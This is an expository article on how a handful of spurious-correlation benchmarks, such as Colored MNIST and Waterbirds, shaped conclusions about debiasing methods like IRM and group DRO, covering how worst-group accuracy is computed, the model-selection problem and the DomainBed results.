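# How a few small spurious-correlation datasets shaped conclusions about debiasing methods

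## Spurious correlations and how debiasing methods are scored

A spurious correlation is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but not everywhere people will use the model. Neural networks readily learn such links because ordinary training reinforces the use of any feature that predicts the label. Since 2019, researchers have proposed many debiasing methods, which change the training procedure, the data or the model and are meant to make a network rely less on spurious features. Much of what researchers believe about which methods work comes from comparisons on mostly the same five datasets.

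*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the stock example of a spurious correlation, a thought experiment in which a network learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture and most of the camel pictures show desert, so the network can do very well by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on a cow standing on a beach. Real systems fail the same way. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the output of a commercial image tagger for three photographs of cows. The tagger labelled the one in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five labels for one of the beach photographs were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". Three photographs are only anecdotal evidence, but the paper also reports error rates for a wildlife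 camera classifier, which got 19.06% of images wrong at the camera sites it had trained on and 41.04% wrong at new sites in the same region, where the overall mix of species was similar.

A new camera site differs in light, vegetation and much else, so the doubled error rate can't be traced to one misleading feature. Hospital data allow a sharper test. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports on a network trained on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, with pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from one and 1.2% from the other. The network was scored by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third. Ranking patients by hospital alone gives 0.861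 on the two-hospital data. A second network could tell the hospital from the image, correctly naming the source of 99.95% of the X-rays from one system, helped by a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture.

The most convincing evidence comes from an experiment in which Zech and colleagues resampled the training data to change only the share of pneumonia cases at each hospital. With equal shares, the AUC was 0.739 at the training hospitals and 0.732 at the new one. With 9.9% at one training hospital and 0.1% at the other, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 at the new one. The new hospital system supplied only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are rough, but the wider gap is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital to predict the disease.

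A core feature, such as the shape of the cow or the state of the lung, defines the label. A spurious feature, such as the grass or the metal token, only correlates with the label in the training data. It becomes a shortcut when a trained model relies on it. A dataset can contain a strong spurious correlation that a given model cannot use. For example, color cannot become a shortcut for a network that receives only grayscale images.

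### Groups and worst-group accuracy

An average score can hide a shortcut. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network that detects collapsed lungs with an overall AUC of 0.87. A radiologist on the team sorted the collapsed-lung cases by whether the patient had a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. The overall score mostly reflected the cases with a drain because they made up about 80% of the positive test cases. A detector would be useful for the patients without a drain, who had not yet been treated.

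Research on debiasing relies on this kind of sorting. A group is all the examples that share one combination of label and spurious attribute, such as collapsed lung with drain or collapsed lung without drain. Two labels and two attribute values make four groups.

Ordinary training takes no account of groups. Its name is empirical risk minimization, or ERM, and it chooses the model weights θ that minimize the average loss over the n training examples:

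$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here x is an input, y is its label, and ℓ is the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. ERM is the baseline that every debiasing method has to beat.

An invented example shows the effect of averaging. A dataset has 1,000 pictures, half of cows and half of camels. The animal appears against its usual background in 950 pictures and against an unusual one in the other 50. One classifier uses only the background. Another uses only the animal's shape and gets 92% right in every group.

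| Group | Pictures | Correct, background only | Correct, shape only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 475 | 437 |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 475 | 437 |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| All | 1,000 | 950 (95%) | 920 (92%) |

The background classifier has three points higher average accuracy, even though it ignores the animals. In a place where half the cows stand on sand and half the camels stand on grass, its accuracy falls to 50%, while the other classifier's stays at 92%.

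The usual score in this field is therefore worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in whichever group the model does worst:

$$\text{WGA}(f) = \min_{g} \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i) = y_i]$$

where n_g is the number of examples in group g, and the bracket counts 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The background classifier scores 0% and the shape classifier 92%.

Worst-group accuracy has weaknesses of its own. It rests on few examples, so in a group of 25 pictures, each one is worth four percentage points. It also covers only the groups that someone has defined. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, meaning that they were right less often when they predicted the class with the lowest precision.

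### The five datasets

Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits tinted so that color correlates with the label. Waterbirds contains bird photographs with substituted backgrounds, mostly water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. CelebA contains celebrity portraits, where the task is to recognize blond hair and the spurious attribute is gender. MultiNLI contains sentence pairs, and a model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" tend to accompany contradiction. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes CivilComments as 2 million public comments from independent news sites. The task is to judge whether a comment is toxic, and mentions of particular demographic groups can mislead the model.

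On these datasets, ERM is much less accurate in the worst group than on average. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained standard networks to convergence and measured 97.3% average accuracy against 60.0% in the worst group on Waterbirds, 94.8% against 41.1% on CelebA, and 82.5% against 65.7% on MultiNLI. The same networks were at least 99.9% accurate on the training examples, even in the worst group. A large network can apply the shortcut to the majority and memorize the few training examples that break it, but memorizing those doesn't help it classify new ones.

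Only Colored MNIST and Waterbirds are strictly constructed. The other three are existing datasets that researchers divided into groups. Constructed datasets are attractive because, as *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out, researchers know in advance which features will generalize in synthetic data. Training also takes little compute, since Waterbirds has only 4,795 training images. Even CelebA is less controlled. *DDB* (2025) notes that most of its blond people are women with long hair, so hair length also correlates with the label, but the standard groups ignore it.

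Shortcuts are harder to identify in medical data, where they aren't known in advance. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks trained to detect COVID-19 lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from outside sources. When they swapped the left and right markers between images, the predictions changed accordingly. But patient positioning also differed between positive and negative cases in both collections, so some of the remaining performance could depend on a shortcut too, and testing at a new hospital can't rule that out.

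The difficulty persists with newer models. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, studied a medical model pretrained on images and text, and found an AUC of 0.840 for X-rays with drains and 0.812 for those without. The gap is small and hard to interpret because the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung came from another network, a problem that does not arise with Waterbirds. When the team looked at five images themselves, three had a visible drain but were labelled "no drain".

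### Choosing a model when the test data differ

Researchers normally split their data into training, validation and test sets. The model learns its weights from the training set. Researchers use the validation set for model selection, which means choosing when to stop training and choosing the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which training itself does not adjust). They keep the test set for the final score. If the split is random, all three sets contain the same correlations. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on a test set with the same arrangement but dropped to guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape.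 Researchers cannot tell which of the two a network has learned if they only use a test set that matches the training set.

The same problem affects validation. Someone choosing between the two cow classifiers by average accuracy on a random tenth of the pictures would expect to see about 95% for the one that uses the background and 92% for the one that uses the shape, and would wrongly keep the background classifier. A debiasing method may well produce a good model for some hyperparameter setting and still fail in practice because nothing in the validation data identifies that setting. Validating on data that resemble the test set solves this, but it uses information about the test conditions that a person deploying the model may not have.

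Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz measured how the choice of validation data affects a comparison between ERM and invariant risk minimization (IRM). IRM, introduced by Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment. An environment is a part of the data collected or built under one set of conditions. On Colored MNIST, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% with validation data from the training environments. With validation data from the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. Whether IRM beats ERM on this dataset therefore depends on the data used to pick the hyperparameters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for model selection is incomplete, which seems right, and that results obtained with access to the test environment need a clear disclaimer.

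### Where the group labels are

For group-based methods, the equivalent question is who has the group labels, which assign each example to its group. Yang and colleagues distinguish three settings.

When the training and validation data both have group labels, a method can use the groups directly. For example, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) minimizes the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss.

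When only the validation set has group labels, a method trains without them, but the researcher still uses them to choose which of many trained models to keep. Just Train Twice (JTT), which retrains a network with extra weight on its earlier mistakes, is usually used this way. Readers can easily mistake such methods for ones that need no group labels at all.

The hardest and most realistic setting, according to Yang and colleagues, has no group labels for either training or model selection. Delzer and Bender (2026) likewise observe in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that such labels are rarely available in practice.

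On six datasets, Yang and colleagues compared several stopping rules that don't use group labels with an ideal rule that always stops training at the best worst-group accuracy. Stopping at the highest average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 15.0 points below the ideal. Stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy, which needs only the ordinary class labels, reduced the gap to 1.8 points. This is encouraging, but probably less general than it looks. The worst-class rule helped most on the four datasets that Yang and colleagues list as having unbalanced classes, where a failing group can lower the accuracy of a whole rare class. In the cow example, the classes are balanced and the background classifier gets 95% in each, so worst-class accuracy would not reveal the problem.

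Even with group labels, model selection can be unreliable. A random validation set of 100 cow and camel pictures would contain two or three cows on sand, so classifying one of them differently would change that group's accuracy by 33 to 50 percentage points. Delzer and Bender found model selection unreliable for this reason when their validation data was about as imbalanced as their training data. They add that papers introducing new methods have often used validation splits with plenty of minority examples, which makes tuning easier than it would be in a hospital.

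*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) defines a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric for ranking methods. A win on one benchmark may show only that a method copes with one cue of one strength, given a certain supply of group labels and a certain way of tuning. Bell and colleagues found that the best method on Waterbirds came second to last on NICO++, another image benchmark, so a winning method should not be assumed to make networks rely less on misleading cues in general. For each method, that conclusion requires wins under other tuning rules and on other data.

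## Colored MNIST and invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimization (IRM) in 2019. They claimed that a network trained in several environments can learn to ignore a misleading cue that nobody has identified, provided the cue's strength varies between environments. They proved a version of this for linear models. For neural networks, their evidence came from a single image dataset, Colored MNIST, which they built for the paper.

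### Building the dataset

MNIST is a standard collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a two-class problem in three steps:

1. They gave every image a preliminary label: 0 for the digits 0 to 4, and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. They flipped that label with a probability of 25%. The outcome is the final label, which the network has to predict.
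3. They colored the digit red if the final label was 1 and green if it was 0, but swapped the color with a probability that depended on the environment. It was 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

These steps determine the expected accuracy of two simple rules. A rule that predicts the label from color alone is wrong exactly when step 3 swapped the color, and one that predicts it from the digit alone is wrong exactly when step 2 flipped the label.

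| Rule | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color only | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Digit only | 75% | 75% | 75% |

In the training data, color predicts the label better than the digit does. When the two disagree, color is right about 65% of the time, so the most accurate rule uses color alone and is right 85% of the time on average. Giving more weight to the harder training environment, as group DRO does, doesn't help, because color is the better predictor in both environments.

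The design depends on the label noise in step 2. Without it, the digit would predict the label perfectly, and a network could reach zero error in every environment by reading the digit. The IRM paper ends with an imaginary conversation between two students, one of whom remarks that ERM is especially useful in that situation. Colored MNIST is therefore an unusually hard case for ERM. It is a good demonstration that ordinary training can fail, but it doesn't show how often real data look like this.

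### From invariance to a gradient penalty

IRM treats a network as two parts: a representation Φ, which turns the image into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. Write R^e for the average loss in environment e. IRM looks for features on which one and the same classifier is the best possible in every training environment:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar{w}} R^e(\bar{w} \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every training environment } e$$

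In Colored MNIST, the constraint rules out color but allows the digit. With the usual loss for two-class problems, the best output for a given cue is the logarithm of the odds that the cue is right. If Φ keeps only the color, the best output has size ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 in the first training environment and ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 in the second, so no single classifier is best in both. If Φ keeps only the digit, the best output has size ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10 in both. The method depends on color having different error rates in the two environments, 20% and 10%. If the rates were equal, color would satisfy the constraint too.

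The constrained problem is hard to solve because checking any candidate Φ means finding the best classifier for it in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues simplified it in stages, first replacing the constraint with a penalty for being far from optimal. The obvious penalty, the distance between w and each environment's best classifier, was unusable because in a linear example it jumps at the solution they wanted. As Φ shrinks the spurious feature towards zero, the best classifier compensates with an ever larger coefficient. They therefore used the gradient of the loss with respect to w, which is zero at an optimum and changes smoothly around it.

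Φ and w are also partly redundant, because w can undo any rescaling of Φ. So they fixed w at the number 1 and let Φ produce the whole prediction. The result is the practical version, IRMv1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1.0}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. The gradient in the second term measures how fast the loss in environment e changes when all the network's outputs are multiplied by a number close to 1. This gradient is zero when the network is neither overconfident nor underconfident in that environment. The penalty weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

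λ matters so much because a rule based on color can incur only a small penalty. A color rule fitted to both training environments together gives outputs of size ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, which is too confident for the first environment and too cautious for the second. The two gradients are 0.087 and −0.087, so the squared penalties add up to only 0.015. The color rule's training loss, summed over the two environments, is 0.28 lower than the digit rule's. The digit rule therefore has a lower total than this color rule only if λ is above about 19. The threshold may differ for other rules that make some use of color.

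A very large λ can also lead training to a useless network that outputs zero for every image. This network also has a gradient of zero, because multiplying zero by anything still gives zero. Only the ordinary loss discourages this solution, and a heavy penalty can outweigh that loss.

Arjovsky and colleagues' proof for invariant risk minimization covers only linear models and requires more training environments as the representation gets larger. They could not extend it to nonlinear networks, though two environments were often enough in their experiments.

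### The reported result and the missing settings

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small networks on the two training environments and averaged ten runs.

| Method | Accuracy in training | Accuracy at test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grayscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible rule that ignores color | 75% | 75% |

ERM failed as badly as the dataset was designed to make it fail. Its training accuracy exceeded the 85% that color alone can give, presumably because the network had memorized some of the images. IRM recovered most of the lost test accuracy. It still relied on color somewhat, since its accuracy fell by 3.9 points between training and test, compared with 0.5 for the grayscale network. Arjovsky and colleagues found that the match between environments was imperfect at the most confident outputs, and suspected that there were too few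 examples there to estimate the differences.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" does not say how λ and the other settings were chosen for this experiment. Its other experiment, on simulated numerical data, used one of the three training environments to choose λ. On Colored MNIST, accuracy on the training environments favors the color rule, as it favored the background classifier in the cow example. The color rule gets about 85% on held-out images from both environments, and 80% or 90% when trained in one environment and validated in the other. The digit rule gets 75% in every case. It would score higher than the color rule only on data in which color is a weak or reversed cue, like the test environment.

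*Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent reproduction on GitHub, came close to the published figures, with more than 70% accuracy in training and more than 60% at test, but only after trying many hyperparameter settings and various tricks. Training could be quite unstable from one random seed to the next. In the most common failure, which the calculation above suggests, too heavy a penalty made the network give the same output for every image and stay at 50% accuracy. This is only one informal attempt, but it is consistent with the method working only within a limited range of λ.

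### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of the four researchers who wrote the IRM paper, compared ERM and IRM in 2020 as part of a much larger study. They objected that many papers in the field tuned hyperparameters by untested rules or did not describe the tuning at all, so readers could not rule out that the test data had guided the choice. They built DomainBed, a software suite that runs every method under the same conditions.

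The first version has seven image datasets, each divided into domains. Besides Colored MNIST, they include Rotated MNIST, which has digits turned by different angles, and Terra Incognita, which has wildlife photographs from different camera sites. The other four, PACS, VLCS, Office-Home and DomainNet, combine images of the same kinds of object from different collections or in different styles, such as photographs and sketches. The nine methods are ERM, IRM, group DRO and six others. Four of the six are designed to make the distribution of features match across domains. Of the other two, Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, and MLDG trains the network to adapt between domains.

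Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain of each dataset in turn and trained on the rest. For every method and held-out domain they drew 20 random hyperparameter settings, and they repeated the whole study three times with new random choices. In total they trained 45,900 networks. They then picked among the 20 settings by three different rules:

- Training-domain validation sets aside a fifth of each training domain and picks the model with the highest accuracy on those images.
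- Leave-one-domain-out validation trains with one training domain missing, measures accuracy on the missing one, and repeats this for each training domain. It picks the setting with the best average and retrains on all of them.
- Test-domain validation picks the model with the highest accuracy on a sample from the held-out domain itself. To limit the advantage, it allows one look per setting, at the end of training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this rule an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark.

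The table below shows the results for ERM and IRM. In the middle columns, the held-out domain is the one with reversed color, as in the original experiment.

| Selection rule | Colored MNIST, average: ERM | IRM | Reversed color only: ERM | IRM | All seven datasets: ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 52.0 | 51.8 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Leave one domain out | 34.2 | 36.3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 63.8 | 62.9 |
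| Test domain | 58.5 | 70.2 | 30.0 | 65.2 | 68.9 | 69.2 |

DomainBed's 52% accuracy on Colored MNIST is an average over three held-out domains, two with accuracy well above chance and one far below it, so it doesn't mean that the networks were guessing. In the first two cases, the training data include the domain with reversed color. Color then agrees with the label in 45% or 50% of the pooled training images, which makes it nearly or completely useless for prediction, so ERM learns the digit. Both methods score about 72 to 73% in these cases. Color is a useful shortcut in training only in the third case, where the reversed domain is held out, and all nine methods score between 10.0% and 10.5% there with training-domain validation.

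IRM does no better than the other methods there because the selection rule favors runs that learn the color. DomainBed draws λ from between 0.1 and 100,000. When λ is small, IRM is almost the same as ERM, so it learns the color and gets the highest validation accuracy. A run that learned the digit would score about ten points lower on the validation images, so it would not be selected.

With test-domain validation, IRM gets 65.2% on reversed color, close to the original 66.9%. This supports the original result to the extent that it shows IRM training can produce a network that relies mostly on the digit. ERM was tuned with the same access to the test domain and the same number of trials but reached only 30.0%, so the access alone does not explain the gap. But anyone who can tune this way has labelled examples of the reversed color and could also train on them, as in DomainBed's two easy cases.

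Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention an earlier proposal to select models by a method's own training loss, including any penalty it adds, rather than by accuracy. For IRM, this would at least account for the mismatch between environments. But totals computed with different values of λ are not comparable, and ranking by the penalty alone would give a perfect score to a network that outputs zero for every input. A workable rule would have to specify how much accuracy to give up for a given gain in invariance, which λ was supposed to determine.

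Across all seven datasets, no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any selection rule. IRM's lead of 0.3 points under test-domain validation comes entirely from Colored MNIST, since its average on the other six datasets is 1.8 points below ERM's. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven in which the domain changes the relation between image and label. In the others, it changes what the images look like, but probably not which label a given image should have. Ye (2022), in *OoD-Bench*, later measured this difference, separating correlation shift, where the link between a feature and the label changes, from diversity shift, where new kinds of images appear. Ye suggests that this difference may explain why specialized methods look no better than ERM. IRM addresses correlation shift, so a low average over datasets that mostly lack it is weak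 evidence against the idea behind IRM, though better evidence against using IRM as a general-purpose method.

### The published version of DomainBed

The version of DomainBed published at ICLR in 2021 covers fourteen methods and 58,000 trained models. With training-domain validation, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report 52.0% for IRM and 51.5% for ERM on Colored MNIST, reversing the order in the first version. Neither version's gap means much, since both methods still get about 10% on reversed color. With test-domain validation, IRM's average fell from 70.2% in the first version to 67.7%, and ERM's fell from 58.5% to 57.8%. On reversed color, IRM fell from 65.2%, with a standard error of 0.8 points, to 58.5%, with a standard error of 3.3 points. IRM still beat ERM, but the size of its advantage depends a good deal on which 20 settings the random search draws.

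The claims about ERM also became more careful. In the first version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that ERM outperforms all previously published results. By the second, a newer method had reached 87.8% on PACS against 85.5% for ERM, and the claim was now about average performance across datasets, where ERM scored 81.9% and the best competitors 81.6%. They also added a warning that broad negative claims are impossible to prove rigorously and that theirs hold only for their own setting. They suggest that so many methods tie with ERM because most of them behave like ERM at some hyperparameter setting.

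A high rank on Colored MNIST can be misleading. The dataset was made to test whether networks ignore color, but one of the added methods, adaptive risk minimization (ARM), ranked first by making better use of color. ARM gives the classifier a summary of the current domain as an extra input. It had the best average under training-domain validation, at 56.2%. Its lead came mainly from scoring 82.0% on the held-out domain where color agrees with the label 90% of the time. No rule that ignores color can exceed 75%, so ARM must have been using color. It scored 10.2% on the domain with reversed color, similar to the other methods.

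### What the penalty can miss

The experiments leave open whether a network that satisfies the IRM penalty has the invariance the method is meant to find. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) used a very small example in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* to show that it may not. They reduced Colored MNIST to two inputs, digit class and color, and a label, each either +1 or −1, and measured squared error. With the original error rates, the ideal IRM problem and the simplified one with a fixed classifier both lead to a predictor that uses only the digit, as intended.

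They then changed the error rates so that the digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. The color disagrees with the label 20% of the time in one training environment, 25% in the other, and 90% at test. The predictors below all use the digit to determine the sign of their output, but differ in its size.

| Method | Output size when color and digit agree | When they disagree | Loss in the two training environments | Loss at test |
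|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Ideal IRM | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRM with a fixed classifier | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

The simplified method relies on color more than ERM does and has a higher test loss, because more than one solution meets its zero-gradient requirement. A predictor of this kind has two free numbers, its output size when the cues agree and its output size when they disagree. The requirement gives one equation for each of the two training environments. An output size of 0.80 in both cases solves both equations, but so does 0.96 when the cues agree and 0.29 when they disagree. The method selects the second solution because it has the lower training loss.

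Adding training environments with other color strengths would not rule out the color-dependent solution. For a given predictor, the gradient changes linearly with the color's error rate, so if it is zero at two different rates, it is zero at all rates. The color-dependent solution's gradient is therefore zero even in the test environment, where its loss is highest.

The example matters less in practice because all three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers and are right 90% of the time in every environment, including the test one. They differ only in confidence, which worst-group accuracy does not measure. The digit is also the stronger cue here, unlike in Colored MNIST. But the example shows that a zero penalty does not prove that a network ignores the spurious feature, and that IRM's success on Colored MNIST depended partly on the error rates its designers chose. Kamath and colleagues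 add that IRM is very sensitive to sampling. A predictor that is exactly invariant for the whole population will usually appear slightly non-invariant on a finite training set, so a strict check would reject it.

Kamath and colleagues summarize a separate objection from Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, who constructed a predictor that almost satisfies the IRMv1 objective and almost matches true IRM in the training environments, yet does no better than ERM in environments far from them. The construction works when the training environments barely overlap, because the network can then identify which one an input comes from. Suppose all the training photographs of cows and camels come from two cameras, one that prints a blue border and one that prints a red border. A network could classify by the animal's shape whenever the border is blue or red, and by the background otherwise. It would be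 indistinguishable on the training data from a network that always uses shape, but it would classify pictures from a third camera by their background.

This objection doesn't apply to Colored MNIST, where every environment contains the same red and green digits in different proportions and a single image doesn't show which environment it came from. It applies much more when the environments are hospitals or camera sites, which a network can often recognize. Kamath and colleagues cite further work arguing that IRM has an advantage over ERM only when the environments overlap substantially. If so, Colored MNIST favors IRM in this respect too.

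### Overfitting and the repairs

Lin (2022) raises a more practical problem in *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, arguing that IRM turns into ERM when the network overfits. A network that fits every training example almost perfectly has almost no loss in any environment. Rescaling its outputs can't reduce the loss much, so the gradients are close to zero and the penalty disappears, whichever features the network used. In Lin's experiments, IRM methods that worked well in the usual settings became significantly worse with a slightly larger network or less training data. This matters for the original result because Arjovsky and colleagues used a small network on a simple task, while most applications use large networks.

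In *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, Galstyan (2022) split the errors of several methods into components and found that most of them fail on Colored MNIST because the invariance their penalties produce on the training domains doesn't carry over to unseen domains.

Researchers have proposed ways to reduce overfitting. Lin's version computes the penalty over a probability distribution of plausible classifiers instead of one fitted classifier, which should make it harder for one overfitted solution to bring the penalty to zero. *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* limits how many of the network's weights can be active throughout training, so that the network is less able to encode spurious features. It reports better generalization than an earlier approach that removed weights only after training and could discard useful features along with spurious ones.

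Both repairs address a real weakness in the penalty and may let IRM work on a wider range of networks, but neither solves the problem of model selection on Colored MNIST. As long as color is the better cue in both training environments, a network that uses color will score higher on held-out data from those environments than one that ignores it, however good the method used to train the second network.

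## Waterbirds and training for the worst group

Arjovsky and colleagues wanted IRM to remove misleading cues that nobody had identified. Group DRO instead assumes that someone has already identified the cue and labelled every training example with its group. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to large neural networks in 2019. They claimed it greatly improves accuracy in the worst group, but only if something stops the network from fitting its training data perfectly. Their evidence came from CelebA, MultiNLI and Waterbirds, a dataset they built themselves.

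### Cutting and pasting the birds

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of photographs of 200 kinds of bird, with a mask for each photograph that marks which pixels belong to the bird. Sagawa and colleagues classed seabirds (such as albatrosses, gulls and pelicans) and waterfowl (such as grebes and mallards) as waterbirds, and everything else as landbirds. They cut each bird out along its mask and pasted it onto a scene from another collection, Places. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set, they gave about 95% of the birds of each class the matching background. *ExMap* (2024) lists the resulting numbers of images:

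| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| All | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |

A rule that uses only the background correctly classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the training images, or 95.0%. On the test set it correctly classifies exactly half, and its worst-group accuracy is 0%.

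A land background predicts the bird type more reliably than a water background does. Of the training images with a land background, 98.4% show landbirds, while 85.2% of those with a water background show waterbirds. Landbirds also make up 77% of the training set. For a waterbird on land, both the background and the class frequencies therefore point to the wrong label, which is presumably why this group is usually the hardest.

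Because the Waterbirds test set is much more balanced than the training set, Sagawa and colleagues compute average accuracy by weighting each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training set. Waterbirds on land count for only 1.2% of this average, so a network could misclassify all of them and still score 98.8%.

### From the worst mixture to the worst group

Suppose the test data contain the same four groups as the training data, but in unknown proportions. Write L_g(θ) for the average loss on group g of a network with weights θ, and q_g for that group's share of the test data. Group DRO looks for the network with the lowest loss under the least favorable proportions:

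$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g} q_g L_g(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad q_g \ge 0,\ \ \sum_g q_g = 1$$

For a fixed network, the sum is a weighted average of the group losses. It can't exceed the largest of them, and it equals the largest when all the test data come from that group. The problem therefore simplifies to

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

ERM minimizes the same sum with q fixed at the training proportions, which are 73.0% for landbirds on land, 22.0% for waterbirds on water, 3.8% for landbirds on water and 1.2% for waterbirds on land.

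Computing every group's loss on the full dataset before each update would be slow. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running weight q_g for each group and adjust it while the network trains. Each step of their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a group g at random, with the same probability for every group, and draw one example from it.
2. Compute the loss ℓ on that example and multiply q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a small step size.
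3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Update the network by ordinary gradient descent, with the step multiplied by q_g.

In an invented example, four groups start with equal weights and η_q is 0.01. After 100 draws from each group, with average losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, the weights are 0.17, 0.17, 0.25 and 0.41. The group with the highest loss now has the largest influence on the network. As its loss falls, its weight grows more slowly and other groups can catch up.

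An earlier algorithm picked the group with the worst average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings, and their main change was the gradual update. They proved that for convex losses, their algorithm's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T steps, so halving the error takes four times as many steps. The loss of a neural network isn't convex, so the evidence for the algorithm there comes from experiments. Their algorithm adds less than 5% to the running time.

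Fixed group weights can't always replace this procedure. For convex losses, some set of fixed weights gives the same solution, but finding those weights requires solving the worst-group problem first. For non-convex losses, there may be no such weights. Sagawa and colleagues construct an example with two data points and one parameter in which group DRO reaches a worst-case loss of 0.6, while every fixed weighting gives 1.0.

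### Group DRO and overfitting

A network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group, so it nearly minimizes both the average loss used by ERM and the worst-group loss used by group DRO. Lin objected to IRM on the same basis, because its penalty disappears when a network overfits. Sagawa and colleagues therefore compared standard training with two ways of preventing a perfect fit. One was a strong penalty on large weights, which adds λ‖θ‖² to the loss, with λ raised from the usual 0.0001 to 1. The other was early stopping, after one pass through the training data instead of 300.

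The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in percent.

| Training | ERM, training set | ERM, test set | Group DRO, training set | Group DRO, test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty | 35.7 | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 |
| Early stopping | 7.1 | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 |

With the strong penalty, the network could not fit every training image. ERM classified only 20 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land correctly, because errors on so few images hardly raise the average loss. Group DRO avoided this, and most of its training accuracy carried over to the test set. Average test accuracy was between 93.2% and 97.4% in all six cases.

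Under standard training, group DRO beat ERM by 16.9 points on Waterbirds, far more than the sampling error of the test set, although Sagawa and colleagues write that it brings no improvement. Their summary is true of CelebA, where both methods score 41.1%, and nearly true of MultiNLI, where ERM scores 65.7% and group DRO 66.4%. The two methods can evidently reach different networks even when both fit the training data perfectly.

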